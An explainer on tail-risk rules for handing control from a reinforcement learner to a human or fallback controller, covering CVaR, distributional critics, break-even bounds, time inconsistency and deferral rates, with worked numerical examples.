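# Tail-risk thresholds for handing control from a reinforcement learner to a human or fallback

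## What a tail-risk handover rule is

A tail-risk handover rule is a test applied to each action a reinforcement learner proposes, before the learner takes it. If the action looks too likely to end very badly, control passes to a fallback, which can be a person, a hand-written controller, or a second learned policy trained to get back to safety. "Tail" refers to the far end of the distribution of outcomes, where the rare and very bad ones are. An action can be good on average and still have too much tail risk for a machine to accept on its own.

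Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the learner, or agent, observes a state $s$ (the positions and speeds of nearby cars, say) and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a score. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and training gradually improves it. Most of the literature scores agents in rewards and calls the running total the return. For safety it is easier to count harm, so flip the sign of the return and treat it as a cost, where higher is worse. The cost-to-go of an action is the total harm that follows it:

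$$Z(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost $t$ steps after the action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. $Z$ is random. For example, the same lane change from the same position can end safely or in a collision, depending on what the other drivers do. A standard agent compares actions only by the mean of $Z$.

### The rule

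Write $\hat\rho(s,a)$ for the estimated tail risk of the action that the agent proposes, and $k$ for the cutoff. The rule is then

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the agent's action} & \text{if } \hat\rho(s_t, a_t^{\text{agent}}) \le k \\ \text{the fallback's action} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the simplest version, the test runs again at every time step, so the agent regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes.

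The cutoff differs from the bound, which is the largest true tail risk that the designer lets the agent take on alone. The two would be equal if risk estimates were perfect, but with learned estimates a designer may set the cutoff lower to allow for error. A false handover occurs when the rule fires although the true risk is within the bound, and a missed handover occurs when the rule does not fire although the true risk exceeds the bound. The deferral rate is the share of time steps at which the rule takes control from the agent, and it is the simplest measure of how much autonomy the agent loses.

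*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) applies a rule of this kind to simulated and physical robots. A task policy pursues only reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated probability of a future constraint violation, such as hitting a wall in the paper's maze illustration, exceeds a cutoff. When the recovery policy acts, the agent sees the result of an action it did not choose, and it may keep proposing the dangerous one. The method therefore records each such step under the action the task policy proposed, so that the agent learns what its proposals lead to while the rule is in force.

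Any estimate of cost-to-go also depends on who is assumed to act afterwards. *Recovery RL* estimates risk from the combined behaviour of both policies, so its estimate is the chance of a violation if this action goes ahead and the handover rule stays on. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained a driving agent by itself and added a backup policy afterwards, so their estimates are for a future with no interventions. If the fallback is competent, a danger ten steps away counts for little when the estimate includes later handovers, but counts in full when it does not. The same cutoff can therefore produce quite different deferral rates with the two kinds of estimate.

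Some handover rules test a quantity other than a tail measure. Hoel and colleagues hand over control when the variance of the predicted return is too high. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a switch between a learned policy and a fallback controller with a goal-reaching property. The switch depends on value estimates, which are predicted averages. A tail-risk rule has the same structure but uses a tail measure for $\hat\rho$.

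### Measuring the tail

Fix a tail level $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes that matters, for example 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that $Z$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

At $\alpha = 5\%$ this is the 95th percentile of cost. Many finance texts label the same quantity by its confidence level, 0.95, so readers have to check which convention a text uses.

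Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, write it as an average of quantiles. In terms of cost their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

An equivalent form needs no quantiles in advance, only a search over one number $c$:

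$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-c,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

The violation probability is the chance that the agent breaks a stated safety constraint, such as "never touch a wall", within a given time span. The time span matters because an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one in a hundred steps. A chance constraint requires the violation probability to stay below a set number.

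If the cost-to-go $Z$ must not exceed some level $c$, then limiting the violation probability with $\Pr(Z > c) \le \alpha$ is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le c$, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. Unlike violation probability and VaR, CVaR depends on how far beyond $c$ the worst outcomes lie.

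All these measures can also serve as constraints on training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) sets limits on expected cost, variance, CVaR and the probability of reaching bad states, which a policy must respect while it learns. These limits apply to the policy's total cost from its starting states, whereas a handover rule applies the measure to one proposed action in one state, before that action is taken.

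### Two actions with the same mean

Suppose action A has a cost of 0 with probability 0.98 and 100 with probability 0.02, while action B always has a cost of 2. Both have a mean cost of 2. The table adds two variants of A in which the rare outcome is worse.

| Action | Mean | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | Probability of the bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 100 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 2% |
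| B: always 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| A with the bad cost raised to 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 400 | 2% |
| 1,000 with probability 0.002, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0.2% |

The worst 5% of A's outcomes consists of the 2% that cost 100 and another 3% that cost nothing, so CVaR is $(0.02 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 0)/0.05 = 40$. With a CVaR bound of 20, A must go to the fallback and B may proceed. A 5% chance constraint on the bad outcome would let A proceed too, but a 1% constraint would not. VaR at 5% ranks A as safer than B, since the 95th percentile of A's cost is zero.

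The 3% of harmless outcomes in that sum is easy to get wrong. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR. For A, whose VaR is 0, this gives the mean, 2. Changing "at least" to "more than" gives 100. The correct value, 40, counts only part of the probability at zero, which Sarykalin and colleagues call splitting a probability atom. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* treats this case in full because losses are normally discrete when people work from scenarios or finite samples. With a bound of 20, using 2 instead of 40 would let the agent keep control of a gamble that it should have given up.

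Raising the disaster's cost from 100 to 1,000 multiplies CVaR by ten but does not change the violation probability. This is the usual argument for CVaR when some failures are far worse than others. The argument has a limit, shown in the last row of the table, where the disaster is ten times as bad and ten times as rare as in A, and CVaR at 5% is still 40. When the bad outcome falls entirely within the worst 5% and every other outcome has zero cost, CVaR is the mean cost divided by $\alpha$. To distinguish that row from A, a designer would need a tail level below 2%. At 0.1%, for instance, CVaR is 100 for A and 1,000 for the rarer disaster.

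CVaR also responds more smoothly than VaR to changes in the tail level. As $\alpha$ falls from 10% to 2%, the CVaR of A rises from 20 to 100, so a bound of 20 stops A at any level below 10%. VaR stays at 0 until $\alpha$ drops below 2%, then jumps to 100. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR changes continuously with $\alpha$ for any distribution, so it has no such jumps. However, CVaR depends on the most extreme outcomes, for which data are scarcest, and Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable.

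Variance, the quantity that Hoel and colleagues test, has a different flaw, which is that it cannot distinguish a small chance of disaster from a small chance of good luck. Suppose an action costs 4 with probability 0.98 and brings a windfall of 96 with probability 0.02. Its mean cost is 2 and its variance equals that of A, so a variance threshold that stops A also stops this action, even though its CVaR at 5% is only 4.

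A learned policy can also have a higher mean return than another but do much worse in the tail. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to limit its speed before it entered a risky region. Two comparison policies accelerated as hard as they could and reached the goal in 24 steps, compared with 33 for the careful policy. The fast policies had a mean return of 79.8, and the careful one 48.0. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the fast policies' return fell to about 16, while the careful one's stayed at 48.0.

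### What the critics output

In practice nobody knows the true distribution of $Z$, so $\hat\rho$ comes from a critic, a neural network that predicts the consequences of an action. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean cost-to-go, a distributional critic predicts its whole distribution, and a safety critic predicts the probability of a future violation.

The training data contain only single steps, not distributions of cost-to-go. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) addresses this with a recursion in which the current cost-to-go has the same distribution as the immediate cost plus the discounted cost-to-go from the next state and action. The critic therefore trains towards its own predicted distribution for the next state and action, scaled by the discount factor and shifted by the cost just observed.

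Their categorical critic, C51, assigns a probability to each of 51 fixed, evenly spaced totals between a lower and an upper limit. The shifted totals rarely land on this grid, so the algorithm splits the probability of each between the two neighbouring grid points. CVaR is then the average of the highest totals whose probabilities add up to $\alpha$, counting only as much of the last one's probability as is needed. The algorithm moves any total above the upper limit back to the limit. On a grid that ends at 100, a disaster with a total of 1,000 therefore counts as 100, and the CVaR of the enlarged action A is 40 instead of 400.

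Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, which reverses the scheme. This critic outputs $N$ movable values, each with a fixed probability of $1/N$, and needs no limits set in advance. Each value estimates the quantile at the midpoint of its slice of probability. Training uses a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile of cost, an estimate that is too low incurs 19 times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 95% of outcomes fall below it. CVaR is then the average of the highest $\alpha N$ values, including a fraction of one value when $\alpha N$ is not a whole number.

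The number of quantiles limits how rare an outcome the network can represent. Suppose a critic has learned every quantile for action A perfectly. Its CVaR at 5% is exactly 40 with 200 quantiles, 39.2 with 51, and 77 with 26. With 20 quantiles it is zero, however long the critic trains, because the highest quantile is the 97.5th percentile and the disaster begins at the 98th.

The implicit quantile network in Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues' *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes the quantile level as an input instead of using a fixed grid of levels. Given a state and a level such as 0.97, it outputs that quantile for each action. CVaR at 5% is the average output over levels drawn at random between 0.95 and 1 (or between 0 and 0.05 for returns). The paper uses 32 draws per decision. Even if the network had learned action A perfectly, the estimate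 from 32 draws would average 40 with a standard deviation of nearly 9, and would fall below a cutoff of 20 about one time in a hundred. Evenly spaced levels avoid this noise.

Later designs have mostly refined the quantile approach. Quantile estimates can cross, so that the predicted 96th percentile lies below the 95th. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that force the estimates into order. It also describes a 2025 network that learns both quantiles and expectiles (a smoother relative of quantiles), with a proof that it converges to the true distribution as the number of both approaches infinity.

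Most of this work uses the distribution to choose among actions or to learn better averages. Dabney and colleagues, for example, had agents maximise the CVaR of the return in six Atari games; scores rose clearly in two games and fell somewhat in two others. Choosing between two actions only requires the critic to rank their risks correctly, but a handover rule compares the estimated risk with a cutoff, so the estimate itself must also be accurate.

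A safety critic is simpler. With $c_t = 1$ if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, the critic in *Recovery RL* learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

The output is one number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ and episodes end at the first violation, it is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ lowers it because distant violations count for less. At 0.9, for example, a certain crash twenty steps ahead scores 0.12. A cutoff of 0.2 on such a critic therefore does not limit the probability of ever violating the constraint to 20%. The number also does not measure severity, so the two versions of action A, with a disaster of 100 or of 1,000, get the same score.

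### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Irreducible risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the environment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Hoel and colleagues illustrate both with driving. At an intersection with a blocked view, an agent can't predict whether another car will emerge, however much training data it has. An agent that has only met normal traffic may also be unsure how to respond to a speeding driver, but it could have learned this with more training.

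In principle, a distributional critic describes only irreducible risk. Bellemare and colleagues state that their distribution captures the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. To estimate uncertainty about the environment, called epistemic uncertainty, Hoel and colleagues train several networks on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. Their combined agent keeps control only if both the spread within the averaged distribution and the differences between networks are small.

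The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in trained networks. Prasad (2026), citing earlier work, notes in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* that the spread a quantile critic outputs mixes them. A rule that hands over only on the epistemic part therefore depends on a split that may be wrong. Even with a perfect split, the rule would miss important cases. Suppose the agent has taken action A a million times and knows its 2% chance of disaster to three decimal places. All its networks agree and epistemic uncertainty is close to nil, so the rule would not hand over, even though the action may be too dangerous for the agent to take alone.

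A human supervisor cannot change the odds of A, which is an irreducible gamble, but may choose B instead, or may have the authority to accept a risk that the designer did not want a machine to accept without asking. The benefit of handing over depends on the fallback's own risk in the same state, so the bound cannot be set from the agent's risk alone.

Testing the tail directly can also account for some ignorance without identifying it separately, if the designer combines the networks appropriately. Suppose nine of ten networks predict that an action will certainly cost 2, and the tenth predicts that it will certainly cost 100. Hoel and colleagues average the networks' quantiles before computing the spread. In this example, averaging gives a predicted cost of exactly 11.8, so a CVaR cutoff of 20 allows the action. Pooling the ten predictions into one distribution gives a 10% chance of a cost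 of 100, so CVaR at 5% is 100 and the rule triggers a handover. Pooling gives no protection, though, in an unfamiliar state where all ten networks are confidently wrong in the same direction.

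## Theory: where the bound should lie and how often the rule fires

A designer who knew every risk exactly would only have to choose where to put the bound. That choice depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be, how burdensome a handover is and how safe the fallback is. Errors in learned risk estimates complicate the choice of cutoff, but the designer needs a target for the bound first.

### The break-even rule

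Take a single decision and one kind of catastrophe, which costs $L$. The agent's proposed action leads to it with probability $p$. If the fallback acts instead, the probability is $q$, and the handover itself costs $c$, which covers things like a supervisor's time or the progress lost to a slower controller. The expected cost is $pL$ if the agent acts and $qL + c$ if the fallback does. A handover therefore pays when

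$$pL > qL + c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > q + \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $L = 10{,}000$, $c = 5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bound is 0.0015. Raising the handover cost $c$ to 50 would raise the bound to 0.006. With $c$ still at 5, raising the catastrophe cost $L$ to a million would lower the bound to 0.001005, almost the same as the fallback's own risk $q$. For very costly catastrophes, the designer therefore needs an accurate estimate of $q$ but only a rough estimate of $c$.

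This calculation uses expected cost, so a 0.0015 chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 15. A designer who wants to give the tail more weight can compare CVaRs. When $p$ and $q$ are both below the tail level $\alpha$, CVaR is $pL/\alpha$ if the agent acts and $c + qL/\alpha$ if the fallback does, because the handover cost is certain while the catastrophe falls entirely within the tail. The condition becomes

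$$p > q + \frac{\alpha c}{L}.$$

At $\alpha = 5\%$ the bound drops from 0.0015 to 0.001025, which means the designer is now willing to give up twenty times as much for the same reduction in risk.

Each switch can also carry a penalty, in addition to the penalty for each step under the fallback. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) includes both penalties in a simulated lane-driving task with one human and one machine driver. The switching policy learned to rely on the machine in light traffic and to bring in the human as traffic grew heavier. With both penalties at zero, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. In the break-even rule, a penalty of $\chi$ per switch adds $2\chi/(nL)$ to the bound for an $n$-step handover, because each handover involves two switches. With a penalty of 20, the bound is 0.0019 for a ten-step handover and 0.0055 for a single step, so brief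 handovers need a much stronger reason than long ones.

### When the fallback is no safer

Many handover rules test only the agent's risk. That works if $q$ is the same everywhere, but a fallback is usually safer in some states than in others. The table applies a fixed bound of 0.0015 and the break-even rule to four states, with $L$ and $c$ as before. The saving from handing over is $(p-q)L - c$.

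| State | $p$ | $q$ | Fixed bound | Break-even rule | Saving from a handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback much safer | 0.02 | 0.001 | hand over | hand over | 185 |
| Low risk, fallback nearly perfect | 0.0012 | 0.0001 | agent acts | hand over | 6 |
| Obstructed view, equally bad for both | 0.02 | 0.02 | hand over | agent acts | −5 |
| Human would take over in mid-skid | 0.02 | 0.03 | hand over | agent acts | −105 |

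Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built the training method SAILR around a relative test of this kind. SAILR compares the risk of taking the agent's proposed action and then following a backup policy with the risk of following the backup immediately. It intervenes when the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold $\eta$, which has the same role as $c/L$. They argue that rules based only on the agent's risk, including, in their view, *Recovery RL*, can be overly conservative in states where the backup doesn't improve safety. The relative test doesn't fire in those states, so the agent remains free to explore.

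A relative test can let risk build up, because each accepted action may leave the backup in a slightly worse position, and the next comparison starts from there. A hundred actions that each use up a margin of 0.0005 can raise the backup's own chance of failure by five percentage points. Wagener and colleagues prove that, if the critic does not underestimate the backup's risk, the combined system's discounted violation probability from the starting state exceeds the backup's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With a margin of $\eta = 0.0005$, the excess is at most 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.5 for $\gamma = 0.999$, so a margin that seems negligible per step may be far too large for a long task.

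The guarantee also assumes that the backup is safe from the initial state, but not from every state the agent might reach later. If $p$ and $q$ are both unacceptable, the relative test still picks the better of the two, but the designer may want a separate absolute limit that makes the system stop or refuse the task earlier.

If a human takes over and accepts the same irreducible gamble, then $q = p$ and the handover incurs $c$ with no benefit. Besides choosing a safer action, the human may be able to gather information. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works better than a milder one for most patients but seriously harms a few. A doctor might be able to order a test that identifies the vulnerable patients. If such a test exists, part of the risk was irreducible only given what the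 machine could observe.

A human can also change the valuation. Rigter suggests letting each patient choose between the treatments according to their own attitude to risk. This does not change $p$, but it replaces the designer's $L$ with the patient's. That can be a good reason to hand over control even when the human has no better information and no safer action.

### One step or the whole future

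The probabilities $p$ and $q$ must cover the same period. Small risks compound, as in the earlier example, where an independent violation probability of 0.001 per step becomes $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, over 1,000 steps. An agent that always stays just within the bound of 0.0015 has a 78% chance of a violation over the same period. No bound fixes this if the fallback's own risk is 0.001 per step, since handing over at every step still leaves a 63% chance of a violation. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.00001.

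*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) compares limits on average safety with limits on whole trajectories. In an episode of $T+1$ steps, if the expected share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta/(T+1)$, the chance of any unsafe step is at most $\delta$, even if violations are not independent. This is because the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed the expected number.

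The converse fails, so the per-step limit can be much too strict. Suppose a robot leaves its safe area in 1% of episodes and stays outside for 50 steps each time. It meets a 1% limit on whole trajectories, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, which is 50 times what the per-step limit allows. Chen and colleagues show that the reward lost by using the stricter limit is at most about $\delta$ times a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint is to satisfy. In a handover rule, the same strictness causes unnecessary handovers.

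One-step probabilities are enough only when an action has no effect on later risk. Entering a narrow lane may be safe but leave no room to avoid the next car. In that case $p$ and $q$ have to cover the whole future, and they depend on who we assume will act in it. Suppose a vehicle is ten steps from an obstacle that the agent handles badly and the fallback handles well. Handing over now leaves a risk of 0.001, which is below the bound of 0.0015.

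| Assumed future after the agent's next action | Risk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent continues alone | 0.3 | hand over now |
| The agent continues and the rule can still fire | 0.0012 | wait |
| The fallback acts from the next step onwards | 0.0011 | wait |

An estimate that assumes the agent continues alone is right only when this is the last chance to intervene, for instance because the supervisor is about to leave. Otherwise the rule fires ten steps early. An estimate that assumes the rule can still fire matches what will happen, but it is circular because the risk depends on the bound. A looser bound leaves the agent in control for longer, so a designer who changes the bound has to estimate the risk again. SAILR avoids this circularity by assuming that the fallback acts from the next step, which makes the risk depend only on the fallback's behaviour. This leaves out the risk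 that the agent's later actions will add, which is the source of the $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ term.

### CVaR at each decision and over the episode

Violation probabilities over different periods combine by the ordinary rules of probability, but CVaR values do not. For example, an agent might reach a certain state in 5% of episodes, and its action there might have a 10% chance of a cost of 100, with all other costs zero. In that state, CVaR at the worst 10% is 100, because every outcome in that tail costs 100. Measured from the start of the episode, that cost has a probability of 0.5%, so CVaR at 10% is $0.005 \times 100/0.1 = 5$. A rule with a bound of 20 hands over control every time the agent reaches the state, even though CVaR for the whole episode is well below 20.

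This is an instance of time inconsistency. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) defines time consistency as the requirement that if one prospect is less risky than another in every situation that could arise at the next step, it is also less risky now. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that applying the same risk measure afresh to the remaining outcome in each period can break this condition. A handover rule that computes CVaR of cost-to-go before every action applies the measure in this way.

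*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how applying CVaR at the same level at each choice can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. In its example, the agent's first action brings a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain cost of 0 and a gamble with a 10% chance of a cost of 2 and a 90% chance of a gain of 1. With gains counted as negative costs, the plan to gamble has a CVaR at 10% of −0.7 when viewed from the start and the plan to play safe has a CVaR of 0, so gambling is better. Once the agent reaches the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of 2 and the safe option still has 0, so the agent plays safe.

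They compare three ways of using CVaR over time. The fixed version applies the same tail level to cost-to-go at every decision, as a simple handover rule does. The precommitted version uses the CVaR of the whole episode and adjusts the tail level along the way. In the example, the second choice arises in exactly 10% of episodes, all of them in the tail as seen from the start, so the right tail level there is 100%, which means comparing average costs. The nested version works back from the last stage, treating each stage's CVaR as a cost when computing the CVaR of the stage before. It is time-consistent but can be extremely cautious. In one variant of the problem, an agent using the nested version accepts a sure cost of 4 at the start to avoid a cost of 5 that has a probability of 0.001 even after the agent has reached the second choice.

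Gagne and Dayan also computed the best policy of each kind for a small grid with a lava pit along the bottom. The reward was 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. At a tail level of 18%, the precommitted agent headed for the positive reward from every square. The nested agent gave up on that reward immediately. The fixed agent set out for it but turned back whenever a slip took it closer to the lava. At much higher or lower tail levels, the three agents behaved more alike.

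*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) traces the fixed version's inconsistency to the fact that the outcomes making up the tail change from stage to stage. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that an agent that chooses the action with the lowest CVaR at each step can converge to a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole episode nor for the nested version. This can happen even when the optimal policy depends only on the current state. Dabney and colleagues used this CVaR-greedy selection with their implicit quantile network.

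The following numbers illustrate one of their counterexamples. Suppose 70% of episodes end at once with no cost and 30% lead to a second state, where the agent can either accept a certain cost of 0.99 or take a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. At a tail level of 20%, the gamble's CVaR in that state is 1, so the greedy agent accepts 0.99. The whole episode then has a CVaR of 0.99, whereas always gambling would give a 9% chance of a cost of 1 and a CVaR of only 0.45. If the fallback is the option with the certain cost of 0.99, a rule that compares the two CVaRs in the second state gives control to a fallback that does more than three times as much harm on average as the gamble.

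Another counterexample shows that the greedy choice can differ from the nested optimum. The agent chooses at the start between a certain cost of 0.99 and a two-stage gamble that costs 1 only if two 30% events both happen. The gamble has a nested CVaR of 1, so the nested optimum is the certain cost. The greedy agent uses the full distribution, which has a 9% chance of harm, and accepts the gamble.

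Lim and Malik's remedy is to carry a threshold through the episode. It starts at the VaR of the whole episode. At each step the agent subtracts the cost already incurred, rescales for discounting, and picks the action with the smallest expected excess over the updated threshold. They prove that this recovers the optimal policy if the critic has learned the right distributions and the optimum is unique and depends only on the current state. They leave open whether training always converges. In their 2022 experiments, the method achieved better CVaR than greedy selection on simulated and real stock-option data. In the Atari game Asterix, greedy selection did worse than ignoring risk, in both the mean and the CVaR at 25%.

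Later work has not made whole-episode CVaR easy to optimise. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also favours measuring risk over the whole trajectory, arguing that nested measures are short-sighted and hard to estimate. But it notes that the best policy may then depend on the history as well as the current state. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) aims to explain why one family of step-by-step methods for the whole-episode problem fails.

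For a handover rule, time inconsistency is not always a defect. Once the agent reaches the rare state, anyone in front of the vehicle faces a 10% chance of disaster, even if the other 95% of episodes go well. A per-decision CVaR suits harms of that kind, while a whole-episode CVaR suits a shared budget, such as total damage to equipment over a shift. With a shared budget, the rule must also track how much has been used. An agent that has used 90 of a budget of 100 can pass a test that ignores past damage, with a CVaR of 15, and still exceed the budget.

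### The deferral rate as a function of the bound

The deferral rate follows from the bound and from how often the agent meets risky situations. Write $d_k$ for the long-run distribution of states when the rule is running with bound $k$. The deferral rate is

$$D(k) = \Pr_{s \sim d_k}\big[\rho(s, a^{\text{agent}}) > k\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the true tail risk of the action the agent proposes. If the states stayed the same whatever the bound, $D$ could only fall as $k$ rose. A designer could then record the agent's risks once and read off the deferral rate for every possible bound. But the rule also changes which states the system visits, which is why $d$ has the subscript $k$.

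Because of this, a looser bound can produce more handovers. Suppose a robot on a wide path proposes, on 10% of steps, to move to a narrow ledge, and the move has a risk of 0.002. On the ledge, every action the robot proposes has a risk of 0.05, and the fallback needs 20 steps to bring it back. With a bound of 0.001, the rule blocks each move to the ledge, and the deferral rate is 10%. With a bound of 0.01, the rule allows the move. The robot then spends an average of 10 steps on the path followed by 20 on the ledge under the fallback's control, so the deferral rate is 67%. The rate falls to zero only with a bound above 0.05. A designer has to run the combined system at each bound of interest to find $D(k)$, because estimates from logs of the agent acting alone can be too high or too low.

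Training under the rule changes the deferral rate again. In SAILR, each intervention ends the episode for the agent and incurs a penalty. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy in this modified task never triggers the rule if every state has at least one action that passes. A relative test guarantees such an action, because the least risky action is never riskier than a fallback that chooses from the same actions. A bound on the agent's risk alone does not guarantee one. On the ledge, every action's risk exceeds 0.01, so the agent can avoid handovers only by not going there.

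An agent with a deferral rate of zero may have lost performance because it has learned to avoid anything that would trigger the rule. Wagener and colleagues show that a perfectly trained agent's return can fall below any other policy's by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a probability of 1%, the loss is at most 2 when the highest possible return is 100.

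### What learning can and cannot remove

Handovers that happen because the agent is in an unfamiliar situation can, in principle, die out. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, in an environment where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent needs prior knowledge or help because an untried action might lead to a permanently good state or a permanently bad one, so without either it cannot safely take the action or ignore it.

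At each step, the algorithm has an ordinary learning method, running in the background, propose an action. The agent then looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on a small share of steps to keep the background learner improving.

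For a task of $T$ steps in a state space with $n$ dimensions, the expected number of questions grows no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the share of steps with a question shrinks at least about as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The shortfall in total reward compared with the mentor grows at about the same rate as the number of questions, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero as $T$ grows. The agent's total excess chance of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor in the same states, also goes to zero.

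The share of steps with a question declines slowly when states have many dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, it reaches 10% after $10^{2n+2}$ steps, which is a million steps for two dimensions and $10^{22}$ for ten. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and add that an initial set of offline data could improve them significantly.

The result depends on several assumptions:

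- What the mentor would do in one state must be nearly as good in similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
- The agent must measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.
- The agent observes the full state, and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. In technical terms, the class has a finite VC dimension, with a limit on how sharply the environment can concentrate on particular states. Without that limit, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

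The theorem applies more widely because it does not require an optimal mentor, but this also means that the agent becomes only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor chooses action A, with its 2% chance of disaster, the agent learns to choose A without asking, and the risk stays at 2%. A tail-risk rule with a 1% bound would instead fire every time the agent proposes A, however many times the agent has seen the outcome.

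When risk is irreducible, experience can reduce handovers only by changing what the agent proposes. If the mentor chooses the safe action B, an agent that imitates the mentor will start to propose B, and the rule will stop firing. An agent trained with a penalty for interventions may find B on its own. If some states have no safe action like B, the deferral rate cannot fall below the rate at which those states occur.

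Rigter's thesis covers both kinds of risk with one measure, the CVaR of the return over both the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in and chance within each environment. A handover rule built on such a measure would fire often at first. As the agent became more certain which environment it was in, the deferral rate would tend to fall towards the level that irreducible risk alone produces.

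### Delegation when incidents cluster

The 63% figure assumed independent steps. In many systems, one error makes the next more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading results then spoil its next diagnosis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. For a single type of incident, the rate at time $t$ is

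$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i),$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline rate, $t_i$ are the times of earlier incidents and $\phi$ is an effect that fades with time. Their full model has two types, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can set off the other.

Suppose, for example, that the baseline is 0.01 incidents per hour and each incident adds 0.05, an effect that halves every two hours. With a bound of 0.03 per hour, the agent keeps control until the first incident raises the rate to 0.06. The human then takes over, and if there are no further incidents, the rate is back within the bound after about 2.6 hours. A handover rule based only on the project's current state would not account for this temporary increase, since two projects of equal quality can have very different recent histories.

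Yan and colleagues first checked whether incident history helps prediction. They fitted models with and without history to logs of coding agents, then tested them on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents. The models with history better predicted the timing and type of incidents. In a second data set, with 9,017 scored decisions and 270 failures, models with history also better predicted whether a decision would fail. The 90% intervals for the gains excluded zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the labels in the coding logs are provisional.

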